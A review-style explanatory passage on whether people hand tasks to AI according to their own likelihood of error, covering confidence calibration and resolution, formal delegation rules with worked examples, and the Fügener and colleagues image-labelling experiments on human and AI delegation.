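# Whether people delegate tasks to AI according to their own likelihood of error, and why this fails on hard items

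## The decision to hand over an item, and the terms used to study it

People who work with an AI system often have to decide which tasks to do themselves and which to pass to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, studied a small version of that decision. Participants saw a photograph with ten possible labels for what it showed, and either picked a label or pressed a button to pass the photograph to an image-recognition AI. Those who passed it on never saw the AI's answer, but it counted as their own. A correct label earned the same payment whether the person or the AI supplied it, so apart from saving effort, the only reason to use the AI was to get more photographs right.

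The question is whether people hand over the photographs they would otherwise get wrong. Someone who did so reliably, and kept the rest, could not score worse than before and would usually score better. But nobody tells them which photographs those are, so they have to judge for themselves how likely they are to be wrong.

### Delegation, advice and automation

An item is one instance of a task, such as judging one photograph, assessing one loan application or pricing one apartment. A person who delegates an item hands it to the AI without first seeing the AI's answer, and that answer is the one that counts. The other common arrangement is advice, in which the person sees the AI's answer and then accepts or overrules it.

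The literature often conflates delegation with taking advice. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use "delegation" for adopting an answer that the AI has proposed and "consultation" for asking an AI for ideas while retaining the final decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies "delegation" to people who use an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking. By the definitions above, both uses of "delegation" describe ways of taking advice.

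The difference matters because advice gives the person information about the item. If the AI proposes "Norwich terrier" and the person was about to choose the same label, they become somewhat less doubtful. If the two labels differ, at least one is wrong, and the person can look again. Someone deciding whether to delegate doesn't see the AI's label, and has only the photograph, a general idea of how good the AI is, and a sense of their own chances of being right. Delegation therefore relies more on self-assessment than taking advice does, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

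Delegating an item is also much narrower than automating a task. A manager who automates a task hands over every item at once, so that decision depends mostly on the average accuracy of the person and the AI. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a revised paper on the same experiments, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) argue that there is more to gain from deciding item by item. An AI learns its rules from training data and a person learns from experience, so the two should tend to fail on different items. When they do, a good division of the work outperforms either one alone, which is called complementarity.

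The benefit of dividing items between a person and an AI depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose an AI labels eight of ten photographs correctly and a person labels seven correctly. If the person's seven include the two that the AI misses, a perfect division gets all ten right. But if the person's seven are all among the AI's eight, no division does better than the AI alone, even though the averages are the same.

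Selective delegation means delegating some items and keeping others according to who is more likely to be right. Usually the person decides which items to delegate. In the reverse arrangement, which researchers call inversion, the AI keeps the items on which its own score is high and passes the rest to a person.

Other researchers study handing over whole activities to AI agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes how much of the work the AI performs, how involved the human stays, and how much the AI directs the activity. These are hard to separate when the task is to label a single photograph, because whoever labels it both does the work and makes the decision. This makes single items convenient to study, but it is also a reason for some caution in applying the results to an agent that works on a project for an afternoon.

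### Hard for most people, or hard for this person

Item difficulty is the share of people who get an item wrong when they work without AI. Fügener and colleagues instead plot the share who get it right, so 80 percent of people get an image at 0.2 on their scale wrong. An item's delegation rate is the share of people who delegate it, and a person's delegation rate is the share of items they delegate.

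An item's difficulty is defined across a group of people, but someone deciding whether to hand the item to AI needs to know their own likelihood of error, which is the chance that they will get that item wrong.

Suppose the photograph shows a dog, all ten labels are breeds, and 20 percent of people choose correctly, so the item's difficulty is 80 percent. A breeder who has kept this kind of dog for years is almost certain to be right. Her neighbour cannot tell the breeds apart and picks at random, so he is wrong nine times in ten. If the AI labels such photographs correctly three times in four, the neighbour should hand the item to the AI and the breeder should not, even though the item's measured difficulty is the same for both.

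According to Fügener and colleagues, the difficulty of an image depends on the picture (a small or half-hidden object is harder to identify), the available labels (dog breeds are harder to tell apart than a zebra, a lion and a tiger), and how familiar the person is with either. A small or hidden object makes the task harder for everyone, but familiarity varies from person to person, so the same image can be easier for the breeder than for her neighbour.

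Researchers can estimate an item's difficulty by showing it to many people. A person's own likelihood of error is much harder to estimate, because each person labels a photograph only once and is either right or wrong. Researchers often compare an item's delegation rate with its difficulty instead. This works fairly well when people know roughly the same things, but it misleads when their knowledge is uneven. On a chart of delegation against difficulty, the breeder who keeps the dog photograph looks like someone who failed to hand over a hard item.

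### Confidence, calibration and resolution

People cannot look up their own likelihood of error, so they rely on confidence, which is their estimate of the chance that they are right. Some studies call this estimate certainty. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, reserves "confidence" for beliefs about the success of one's own judgments and actions, and uses "certainty" for beliefs about other quantities, such as the tilt of a line.

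Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches their average accuracy. Resolution is how well confidence separates the items the person gets right from those they get wrong. For example, someone who is 50% confident in each of four answers and gets two right has perfect calibration but no resolution.

| Photograph | Confidence | Answer |
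|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | right |
| B | 75% | wrong |
| C | 25% | right |
| D | 25% | wrong |

Average confidence is 50 percent and half the answers are right, so calibration is perfect. But average confidence is 50 percent on both the right answers and the wrong ones, so resolution is zero. The person knows how often they fail but not on which items. If they keep A and B and hand over C and D, they keep one right answer and one wrong one, which is what they would average by choosing two items at random.

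Psychologists also use a stricter version of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence separately. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the formulas. Take N answers in all, of which a share *a* is right. At confidence level *j*, let *f*ⱼ be the stated confidence, *n*ⱼ the number of answers and *a*ⱼ the share of them that are right. Then:

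Calibration error: C = (1/N) × Σ *n*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)²

Resolution: R = (1/N) × Σ *n*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *a*)²

For the four photographs, R is zero and C is 0.0625, because half of the answers given at 75 percent and half of those given at 25 percent were right. On this measure the person is somewhat miscalibrated after all. Someone with no resolution can get C to zero only by stating their true average for every item.

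Both quantities are part of a single score for the quality of confidence judgments, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score equals *a*(1 − *a*) + C − R, and lower is better. In the example, it is 0.25 + 0.0625 − 0 = 0.3125.

A person can also have poor calibration and good resolution. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who rates every correct answer at 90 percent and every error at 80 percent, while getting only 60 percent right. This person could hand over exactly the items they get wrong by delegating everything rated below 85 percent. But if they take their ratings at face value and compare them with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, they will keep every item. Resolution lets a person separate their errors from their correct answers, and calibration helps them choose the right threshold for delegating.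 In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) make the same distinction for someone reading a confidence score, who will misinterpret the score if calibration is bad and get no information from it if there is no resolution.

The names vary between fields. Psychologists often call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity" and discuss calibration under the heading of bias or overconfidence. Fügener and colleagues use "metaknowledge", the ability to know what one knows and does not know, to cover both. Confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 4 can reveal resolution but not, on their own, calibration, because a "3" does not stand for a particular probability of being right. A stated probability of 70 percent can be checked against how often such answers turn out right.

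Comparing resolution on easy and hard items requires care because resolution depends on how well people do the task. Someone who guesses blindly among ten labels will sometimes be right, but can't tell which guesses are right. Rahnev (2025) compared measures of metacognitive ability and found many strong dependencies on task performance. As one remedy, Fleming and Lau recommend using a person's answers to estimate how much information they have, then calculating what fraction of it is reflected in their confidence ratings. They call that fraction metacognitive efficiency.

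Low resolution *within* a set of hard photographs need not harm delegation, though, because a person who knows they are guessing on all of them can hand them all over. Delegation suffers when hard photographs feel like easy ones.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists distinguished between judging one's chances of success and acting on that judgement well before anyone studied delegation to AI. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, such as recognising the shape of an ear or recalling the name of a breed, and a meta level, which holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down.

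They treat noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it as logically independent. A person can notice a problem without responding usefully, or respond promptly to a mistaken judgment. They also treat introspection as an imperfect instrument whose distortions should be measured, so they don't assume that people's reports about their own minds are accurate. Even a distorted self-assessment can affect what a person does next, so a false sense of being right has consequences.

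Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extend this framework from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They compare the process to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and can switch the furnace on or off. People act on an answer when they are confident in it. When they are unsure, they hesitate, gather more information or change their approach, and if they feel incapable of the task, they may seek help or give up. In one example, an engineer designing a bridge senses that something is wrong with the plan and calls a colleague about other materials. Pressing a button to pass a photograph to an AI is the same kind of action. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an article on property and finance professionals who could delegate predictions to an AI, explicitly treats delegation as a control decision.

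The thermostat comparison fails in one respect, because people cannot measure their own accuracy directly the way a thermostat measures temperature. They have to infer it from cues such as how easily an answer came to mind.

Nelson and Narens separate judgments about an answer already given from judgments about an answer still to come. A person deciding whether to delegate often has not settled on an answer yet, so the second kind is more relevant. It is close to what Ackerman and Thompson call the initial judgment of solvability, a quick impression of whether one can solve the problem at all. They described research on this judgment as still in its infancy, but in their model it governs whether a person tries, gives up or looks for help. Researchers who collect confidence ratings after the answer may therefore be measuring something slightly different from the feeling that leads a person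 to delegate.

### What has to hold for selective delegation to work

Three links connect a person's errors to a better result:

1. Confidence tracks accuracy. The person is less sure on the items they would get wrong.
2. Delegation tracks confidence. The person hands over the items they are less sure of.
3. The AI is better than the person on the items handed over.

Fügener and colleagues list similar conditions: complementarities must exist, and whoever delegates must recognise them and then follow an efficient rule.

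Any one of these links can fail on its own. Someone who is certain that a malamute is a husky will keep the photograph and label it wrong, however willing they are to use the AI. Someone else may doubt their answer but keep the photograph anyway, because they enjoy the puzzle or dislike giving up control. A third person may have accurate doubts and hand over every photograph they doubt, but they gain nothing if the AI cannot label those photographs either.

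There is some disagreement over what people base delegation on. *Knowing (Not) to Know* draws on the theory of metacognition and takes the view that people mainly ask whether their own ability is sufficient, without weighing it against the AI's. Biswas and colleagues describe an older model from automation research, in which people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, use perceived difficulty, belief in one's own ability and belief in the AI's. People who consider only their own confidence can follow it faithfully and still hand over items on which the AI does worse than they would have. How often that happens depends on the AI's accuracy, in a way the formal delegation rule specifies exactly.

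Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Psychologists who collect an answer and a confidence rating test whether confidence tracks accuracy, which doesn't require an AI. Studies of people who may ask for a hint, a reminder or a second opinion test whether doubt leads to action. The image experiments and their successors can cover the whole chain if the researchers record confidence, delegation, and both the person's and the AI's answers on the same items. If they report only the final score, readers can't tell which link caused a poor result. Surveys and observation of people at work show what people hand over, or say they would, but researchers seldom have an answer key to check whether the person or the AI would have been right.

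## Theory: what good delegation requires and what it is worth

### The delegation rule

Let *p*ᵢ be a person's chance of getting item *i* right and *q*ᵢ the AI's chance. The person's own likelihood of error is then 1 − *p*ᵢ. Someone who keeps every item can expect a score equal to the sum of all the *p*ᵢ. Handing over item *i* replaces *p*ᵢ with *q*ᵢ and affects no other item, so:

Expected score = Σ *p*ᵢ (all items) + Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) (delegated items only)

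The score is highest when the second sum contains every positive difference and no negative one. So the person should delegate an item when the AI is more likely than they are to get it right, and otherwise keep it. This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the person has no better use for the time.

Following the rule requires a person to estimate, for every item, both their own chance of being right and the AI's. A simpler rule is to "delegate when unsure", which means handing over every item on which one's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If the AI is equally likely to be right on every item, the simpler rule works as well as the full one, provided the threshold equals the AI's accuracy. If the AI's accuracy varies across items, the two rules may or may not agree.

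### Three AIs with the same average accuracy

Suppose a person working alone answers 100 items, 60 easy and 40 hard. They are right 90 percent of the time on the easy items and 45 percent of the time on the hard ones, so they can expect 54 + 18 = 72 right answers.

Suppose the same person can delegate to an AI that is right 77 percent of the time on every item. Delegating the 40 hard items gives an expected score of 54 + 30.8 = 84.8, while delegating 40 items at random gives 74.0. Random delegation gains 2 points over working alone because the AI is 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Choosing the hard items adds another 10.8 points. A random 40 contains about 16 hard items, and each time the person delegates a hard item in place of an easy one, the expected score rises by 0.45.

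It's more realistic to assume that the AI also does worse on the hard items. If it is right 85 percent of the time on easy items and 65 percent on hard ones, it still averages 77 percent, but delegating the hard items now yields 54 + 26 = 80 percent. That is still better than either the person or the AI alone, but the gain is more than a third smaller.

With a third AI, delegating when unsure lowers accuracy. Suppose the person gets 83.3 percent of the easy items and 55 percent of the hard ones right, and the AI gets 95 percent and 50 percent. The averages are again 72 and 77. The person is right to feel less sure about the hard items, but the AI does even worse on them. Delegating the hard items gives 50 + 20 = 70, less than the 72 the person scores alone. Delegating the easy ones gives 57 + 22 = 79.

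| AI's accuracy (easy / hard) | Person's accuracy (easy / hard) | Delegate the 40 hard items | Delegate 40 at random | Delegate the 60 easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% / 77% | 90% / 45% | 84.8 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| 85% / 65% | 90% / 45% | 80.0 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| 95% / 50% | 83.3% / 55% | 70.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

The random column never changes, because it depends only on the averages. The other columns depend on whose accuracy falls faster as items get harder. With the first two AIs, the person's accuracy drops by 45 points between easy and hard items and the AI's by 0 or 20. With the third, the person's drops by 28 points and the AI's by 45. "Delegate when unsure" picks the right items only if the AI beats the person where the person is unsure and loses where the person is sure. (An AI that is better on both kinds should simply get everything.)

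Someone in the third situation can't discover the problem by examining their own confidence, however accurate it is. They have to know something about where the AI fails.

### Whether people compare themselves with the AI

The older model from automation research, in which people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, comes close to the full rule. Its usual source is Lee and Moray (1994). *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) cites them for the finding that people often forgo automation when their self-confidence is higher than their trust.

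The underlying experiments used a simulated pasteurization plant that operators could run by hand or through three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence over many trials. A time-series model that combined these ratings with individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so two people with identical ratings could still divide the work differently.

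Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same relationship in newer tasks. In a warehouse-management task, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder changed neither their use of automation nor their self-confidence. When participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a further experiment, perceived workload influenced use. Difficulty seems to affect what people delegate only to the extent that they notice it.

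*Knowing (Not) to Know* argues instead that people decide whether to delegate mainly by how confident they are in themselves. According to the paper, metacognitive control exists to save mental effort, and a person can give up on a problem that seems too hard for them without considering how good the alternative is.

In the article's experiments, explanations of the AI's logic lowered people's self-confidence and increased delegation. These results fit this view, but they also fit Lee and Moray's account, because if self-confidence falls and trust stays the same, trust will exceed self-confidence on more items. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to change how good people believe the AI is without changing their self-confidence, and see whether delegation changes.

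Within a single task, the accounts may be hard to distinguish. Lee's operators rated their trust in a controller, which is a much broader judgment than trust in how it handles one item. Someone who trusts an AI equally on all items delegates whenever their self-confidence falls below that fixed level of trust, so they also delegate below a threshold, as someone who considers only their own confidence would.

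The accounts differ on where the threshold comes from. A person who compares themselves with the AI will raise the threshold when the AI is better. A person who asks only "am I good enough at this?" might delegate everything below 60 percent confidence, however good the AI is. They would then keep items at 70 percent confidence that they should delegate to an AI that is right 77 percent of the time, and delegate items at 55 percent that they should keep when the AI is right half the time. Neither approach helps with the third AI above unless the person trusts it less on the hard items.

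### Why the easy items may belong to the AI

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, seem to recommend against delegating hard items. They ask how an organization should divide judgment tasks between an AI working alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people working without it. In their model and in their data, the best division gives relatively easy tasks to the AI, relatively difficult ones to people without AI, and those in between, where people and the AI perform about equally well, to people with the AI's advice.

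They distinguish two types of complementarity. Between-task complementarity is the kind already described, in which the person and the AI are good at different tasks. Within-task complementarity means that a person who sees the AI's answer can improve on it, because they accept correct advice more readily than incorrect advice.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, the online appendix, derive the boundaries between the three arrangements. Let *r* be the chance that a person who would have been wrong adopts correct advice, and *w* the chance that a person who would have been right gives way to incorrect advice. Define the AI's relative performance as its odds of being right divided by the person's odds:

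ρ = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

- The person does better alone than with advice when ρ < *w* / *r*.
- The AI does better alone than the person with advice when ρ > (1 − *w*) / (1 − *r*).
- Advice is best between those two values.

If people follow correct and incorrect advice equally often, both boundaries equal 1 and advice is never the best option. A person should then delegate when *q* exceeds *p*, which is exactly when ρ exceeds 1. If *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.4, the boundaries are 0.67 and 1.5. A person who is right 75 percent of the time should then take advice from an AI whose accuracy is between about 67 and 82 percent, and delegate the item to a more accurate one.

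*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result: a person with AI advice can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more the person and the AI overlap, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the advised person can do better than either alone.

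To test their model, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used data from a 2019 experiment in which 146 people labelled 100 images without help and 160 others labelled them with an AI's advice. The AI labelled 77 of the images correctly. The researchers ranked the images from easy to difficult by how certain the AI was about each one, not by how often people got them wrong.

This explains most of the apparent conflict. The fitted accuracy of one person working alone is 0.44 + 0.31 × the AI's certainty, which gives about 73 percent when the AI is 95 percent certain and about 56 percent when it is 40 percent certain. People's accuracy therefore falls with the AI's certainty, but much less steeply. The AI should take the images on which it is certain, and people should take the rest.

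The same set of items can support both "give the AI what is easy for the AI" and "give the AI what is hard for the person". Suppose there are 25 items of each of these kinds:

| Kind of item | Person right | AI right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 90% | 90% | either |
| Easy for the person only | 90% | 50% | keep |
| Easy for the AI only | 50% | 90% | delegate |
| Hard for both | 50% | 50% | either |

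The person and the AI would each score 70 alone. The pair scores 80 whether the person hands over the 50 items that are hard for them or the AI takes the 50 items that are easy for it. The two policies differ only on items that are easy for both or hard for both, and on those it makes no difference who answers. It does matter when the AI does worse than the person on the items that are hard for both, as the third AI did.

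People deciding what to delegate can feel their own doubt but usually can't see how certain the AI is. An organization with access to the AI's confidence scores can sort cases by them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another analysis, from 2025, which also found that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and send uncertain ones to people. Once the cases are divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions as well adds little.

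Another reason not to read the result as advice to an individual is that "people working alone" on the difficult images means groups of people without AI. A single participant deciding whether to delegate has no such group. With enough people to average one per image, the best division in the study gave 64 images to the AI, 16 to single people with AI advice, and the last 20 to groups of about four. When the AI is 40 percent certain, a group of five is right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for one person.

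Compared with having one person label each image, giving every image to the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, giving everyone advice raised it by 11.7, and the best mixture raised it by 19.5. The mixture gained 24.0 points in a subgroup with high between-task complementarity. In one with low complementarity it gained 9.1, slightly less than full automation gained there. Where the AI was worse than people on average, full automation lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but the mixture still raised it by 6.8. Delegating to an AI can therefore be worthwhile even when it is less accurate than people overall.

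Fügener, Walzner and Gupta also consider people who have other work to do. If delegating an item frees enough time to get *v* more right answers elsewhere, the person should delegate whenever *q* + *v* > *p*. In one of their examples with low between-task complementarity, the person is never more than 10 percentage points better than the AI, so a *v* of 0.1 is enough to justify delegating every item.

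### What resolution is worth

The examples with easy and hard items assumed that the person can tell them apart. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out what happens when confidence only imperfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure resolution as the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone whose confidence carries no information and 1 for someone who always knows when they are wrong.

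They mainly apply the model to the AI's resolution, but it works for either partner. Take an AI with the same accuracy *A* on every item and a person with average accuracy θ. Let *d* be the distance between the person's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. If the person sets the best possible threshold, the combined accuracy is:

*A* × [θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

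where *r* = (logit *A* − logit θ)/*d* − *d*/2, logit *x* is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This *r* has nothing to do with the weight on advice above.) The first bracket is the share of items the person delegates, and the last term is the share they keep and get right. For a person who is right 72 percent of the time and an AI that is right 77 percent of the time, the formula gives:

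| Person's resolution | Best share to delegate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 77.0 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 77.9 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 80.3 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 83.2 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 28% | 93.6 |

A weak sense of one's own errors helps very little here. At a resolution of 0.6, a person who does everything right scores less than one point higher than someone who delegates everything. The gains become substantial only when resolution is good.

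People with poor resolution should also delegate more. Someone with a resolution of 0.6 should delegate about three-quarters of the items, since they have few reliable grounds for keeping any. If they keep most items instead, they lose out both by choosing badly and by delegating too little to an AI that is better on average.

Resolution can matter more than skill. In the same model, a person who is right 65 percent of the time with a resolution of 0.9 reaches about 85 percent with this AI, while the person who is right 72 percent of the time with a resolution of 0.7 reaches about 80 percent. But Li and Steyvers point out that when one partner performs at chance, the other's resolution makes no difference, because the better partner should always decide.

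Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, checked the formula against simulated human-AI pairs. They combined people's labels and confidence ratings for distorted photographs with the outputs of image classifiers, and used the answer from whichever partner was more likely to be right given its confidence. Predicted and simulated accuracy correlated at 0.92, whether they varied the AI's resolution or the person's. But a statistical rule chose between the answers, so the results show how useful human confidence is when it is used perfectly.

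Their behavioural experiment tested advice, with 110 people judging which colour of moving dot was most common. Four groups were each advised by an AI that was right 66 percent of the time, and the only difference between groups was how well the AI's stated confidence tracked its errors. People's final accuracy rose from 67 percent when the AI's confidence was uninformative to 78 percent when it was almost perfectly informative. People also reached 78 percent with an AI that was right only 55 percent of the time but had equally informative confidence.

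In the 2019 image data, by contrast, telling people how certain the AI was made almost no difference to their accuracy. They gave less weight to incorrect advice but also slightly less to correct advice. One possible reason is that Li and Steyvers showed participants the correct answer after every trial, so participants could learn what the AI's confidence meant, whereas the people labelling images found out how they had done only at the end.

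### When a person cannot tell two kinds of case apart

Even people who judge their own likelihood of error perfectly may delegate badly if cases that look the same to them differ for the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. A person sees some features of a case and the AI sees others. Cases that share the features the person sees form a category, and the person has to make the same decision for all of them. They delegate the category if the AI's expected performance across it is better than their own.

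The 40 hard items, on which the AI is right 65 percent of the time, might be of two kinds, with 20 items each. The AI is right 95 percent of the time on the first kind and 35 percent on the second. The person is right 45 percent of the time on both and can't tell them apart, so their best choice is to delegate all 40, which gives a total of 80. Someone who could tell them apart would delegate only the first kind and score 82.

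The opposite can also happen. If only 10 of the hard items suit the AI, and it is right 25 percent of the time on the other 30, it averages 42.5 percent across the category. The person should then keep all 40, including the 10 that the AI would almost certainly get right. A researcher with the answer key would see over-delegation in the earlier case and under-delegation in this one, even though the person made the best decision they could both times.

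This also affects which AI is best to delegate to. Greenwood and colleagues give an example with 16 equally likely situations, in which the person can see four categories and the AI can see four. The right action is a number, and the loss is the squared distance from it. In one of the person's categories, the right action is always the same, so the person handles it perfectly.

An AI optimized for all 16 situations gives the person and AI together an average loss of 54.5. If the designer ignores the category that the person handles and optimizes the AI for the other three, their average loss falls to 5.3. The second AI does worse on its own, with an average loss of about 268, compared with 202 for the first. The improvement depends on the person never delegating the category that the designer left out.

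Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know whether they or the AI would do better in each category, perhaps from experience with the AI or from other users. Someone who is new to an AI and gets no feedback on its answers would find this hard to know. They may know fairly well which items are difficult for them but still have to guess whether those items are also difficult for the AI.

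## The image classification experiments

Andreas Fügener, Jörn Grahl, Alok Gupta and Wolfgang Ketter ran experiments on labelling photographs from August 2018 to early 2021. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), they conclude that people and AI together can outperform an AI that is better than people, but only when the AI delegates to people. They attribute the failure when people delegate to the AI to a lack of metaknowledge. The two manuscripts they wrote before the work appeared in a journal agree on average accuracy in both main experiments, but their regressions for the second experiment differ slightly.

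### The task, the pay and the classifier

The researchers took 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for training and testing image classifiers. Each of the ten possible labels came with thirteen example pictures, so someone who had never heard of a malamute could compare the dog in the photograph with the examples.

Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for pay. After a quiz and a practice photograph, they went through all 100 photographs in random order. In the first experiment they earned 50 cents plus 5 cents per correct label, and another dollar if they afterwards estimated their number of correct labels to within five. The average participant earned $4.45 in just under an hour.

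The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier from 2016. It gives each category a score that can be read as the probability that the category is correct, and it answers with the highest-scoring one. It labelled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly, and its top scores averaged 0.769, so its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. People who could delegate learned the AI's accuracy before they started, which gave them a sensible threshold for delegating when unsure. They did not find out how they or the AI had done on any particular photograph.

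The comparison between people and the AI was slightly uneven. People chose among ten labels, while the classifier appears to have chosen among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses for 94 of the photographs.

### Who delegates better

The first experiment had 449 participants. Of these, 149 labelled the photographs alone and 154 could delegate to the AI. The other 146 also worked alone, and the researchers later used their answers to work out what would happen if the AI delegated to people.

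| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 13.2 |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% | 10.1 |
| AI alone | 77.0% | |
| AI that can delegate to people (inversion) | 87.0% | 4.2 |
| Best possible division | 89.9% | |

People who could delegate scored about 2.4 percentage points higher than people who could not. If the option made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. Those who could delegate also scored significantly lower than the AI alone, so the average participant would have earned more by delegating all 100 images. Inversion did far better, and only three of the 146 pairings of the AI with a person scored below the AI's 77 percent.

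The best possible division of the work counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI labelled it correctly. Its score was 89.9, which means that people were right on about 13 of the 23 photographs that the AI got wrong, or 56 percent. They were right on about 76 percent of the photographs that the AI got right. The errors were therefore somewhat correlated, and if they had been unrelated, the best possible score would have been 93.5. Dividing the work well could still have improved accuracy substantially. People who could delegate gained about 2 of the 18 points available to them, while inversion gained 10 of the 13 available to the AI.

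### How inversion reached 87 percent

The 146 people in the inversion group labelled all 100 photographs without knowing the AI's decisions, and the researchers simulated the delegation afterwards by combining the answers. They used the AI's label if its top score for a photograph was at least 0.717, and the person's label otherwise. The threshold was the average accuracy of the people who had worked alone, so the AI kept a photograph when its own estimated chance of being right was at least as high as an average person's.

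In the 2019 working paper, Fügener and colleagues report that the AI was right on 98.6 percent of the photographs it kept. Because every pairing used the same photographs and threshold, this percentage implies that the AI kept about 70 and got one wrong. It delegated the other 30 or so, including 22 of the 23 it would have mislabelled.

To reach 87 percent overall, people must have correctly labelled between 54 and 61 percent of the photographs the AI passed to them. That is well below their usual 72 percent, so these photographs were hard for people too. But the AI would have been right on at most 29 percent of them. This explains why almost everyone improved the AI's score, even people who were not very good at the task.

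The exact threshold did not matter much. Accuracy stayed above 84 percent for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81, the range that covers the middle half of the people who worked alone.

The simulation leaves out how people might react to inversion. Someone who receives only the photographs that are hard for the AI might concentrate harder or lose interest. The researchers had everyone label the full set so that any difference in accuracy would come from the division of work and not from a change in how people labelled. The AI's rule for delegating was also fairly crude, since it compared its own chance of being right on each photograph with people's average accuracy across all of them. Hemmer (2023) describes a more refined design, in which the AI also learns from people's answers during training and hands an item to a person when it expects the person to be more likely to be right.

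How well people delegate still matters, even though inversion works much better. The researchers explain why in *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), a short piece for a general audience. They expect inversion to spread because of its benefits, and they call it a "looming threat" because the AI then tells people what to do and when. But they also expect people to keep some decisions, such as critical medical ones, for cultural and ethical reasons. In those settings, any benefit from dividing the work depends on people delegating well.

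### Easy photographs and hard ones

The researchers compared how often people delegated each photograph with the share of people working alone who had labelled it correctly, to see what had gone wrong when people delegated. Across all 100 photographs, people delegated the harder ones somewhat more often. The researchers then split the photographs at 70 percent correct, which is close to people's average accuracy, and fitted a separate line to each group.

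For the 59 easier photographs, the slope was −0.535, with a standard error of 0.067. When the share of people who got a photograph right rose by 10 percentage points, the delegation rate fell by about 5. For the 41 harder photographs, the slope was 0.029, with a standard error of 0.104, so there was no detectable relationship. The fitted lines give these delegation rates:

| People who label the photograph correctly alone | People who delegate it |
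|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 65% | 19% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% |

People were no more likely to delegate a photograph that four out of five people get wrong than one that only a third get wrong. Given the standard error, delegation could rise or fall slightly with difficulty among the hard photographs, but not as steeply as it changes among the easy ones. Fügener and colleagues describe delegation on hard photographs as random, but the average across people could be flat without each person choosing at random.

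The researchers preregistered their hypotheses about average accuracy, but they found the split while investigating why people delegated badly. The pattern appeared again in the second experiment with new participants, so the lack of preregistration is less of a concern. However, both experiments used the same photographs, so the finding about hard items is still based on 41 pictures.

People also delegated very little. Even when a photograph was hard, more than 80 percent of people typically classified it themselves. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later article on delegation, treats delegating too seldom and delegating the wrong tasks as separate problems, and people in this experiment seem to have done both.

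The photographs that people did delegate were reasonable choices, though. In the delegation group, people were right on 74.9 percent of the photographs they kept. If they delegated about 13 percent of the photographs, as people did in the second experiment, the AI must have been right on roughly two-thirds of those for overall accuracy to be 74.0 percent. If this group was as able as the one that worked alone, they would have got only about half of the delegated photographs right themselves. On this rough estimate, people delegated photographs on which they were weak and the AI was better, but they kept many more that they should also have delegated.

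Participants also overestimated how many photographs they had labelled correctly, by 8 percent on average, and a typical guess was 21 percent too high or too low. The researchers could learn something about calibration from these guesses, but to measure resolution they needed a confidence rating for every photograph.

### Explaining the rule and enforcing it

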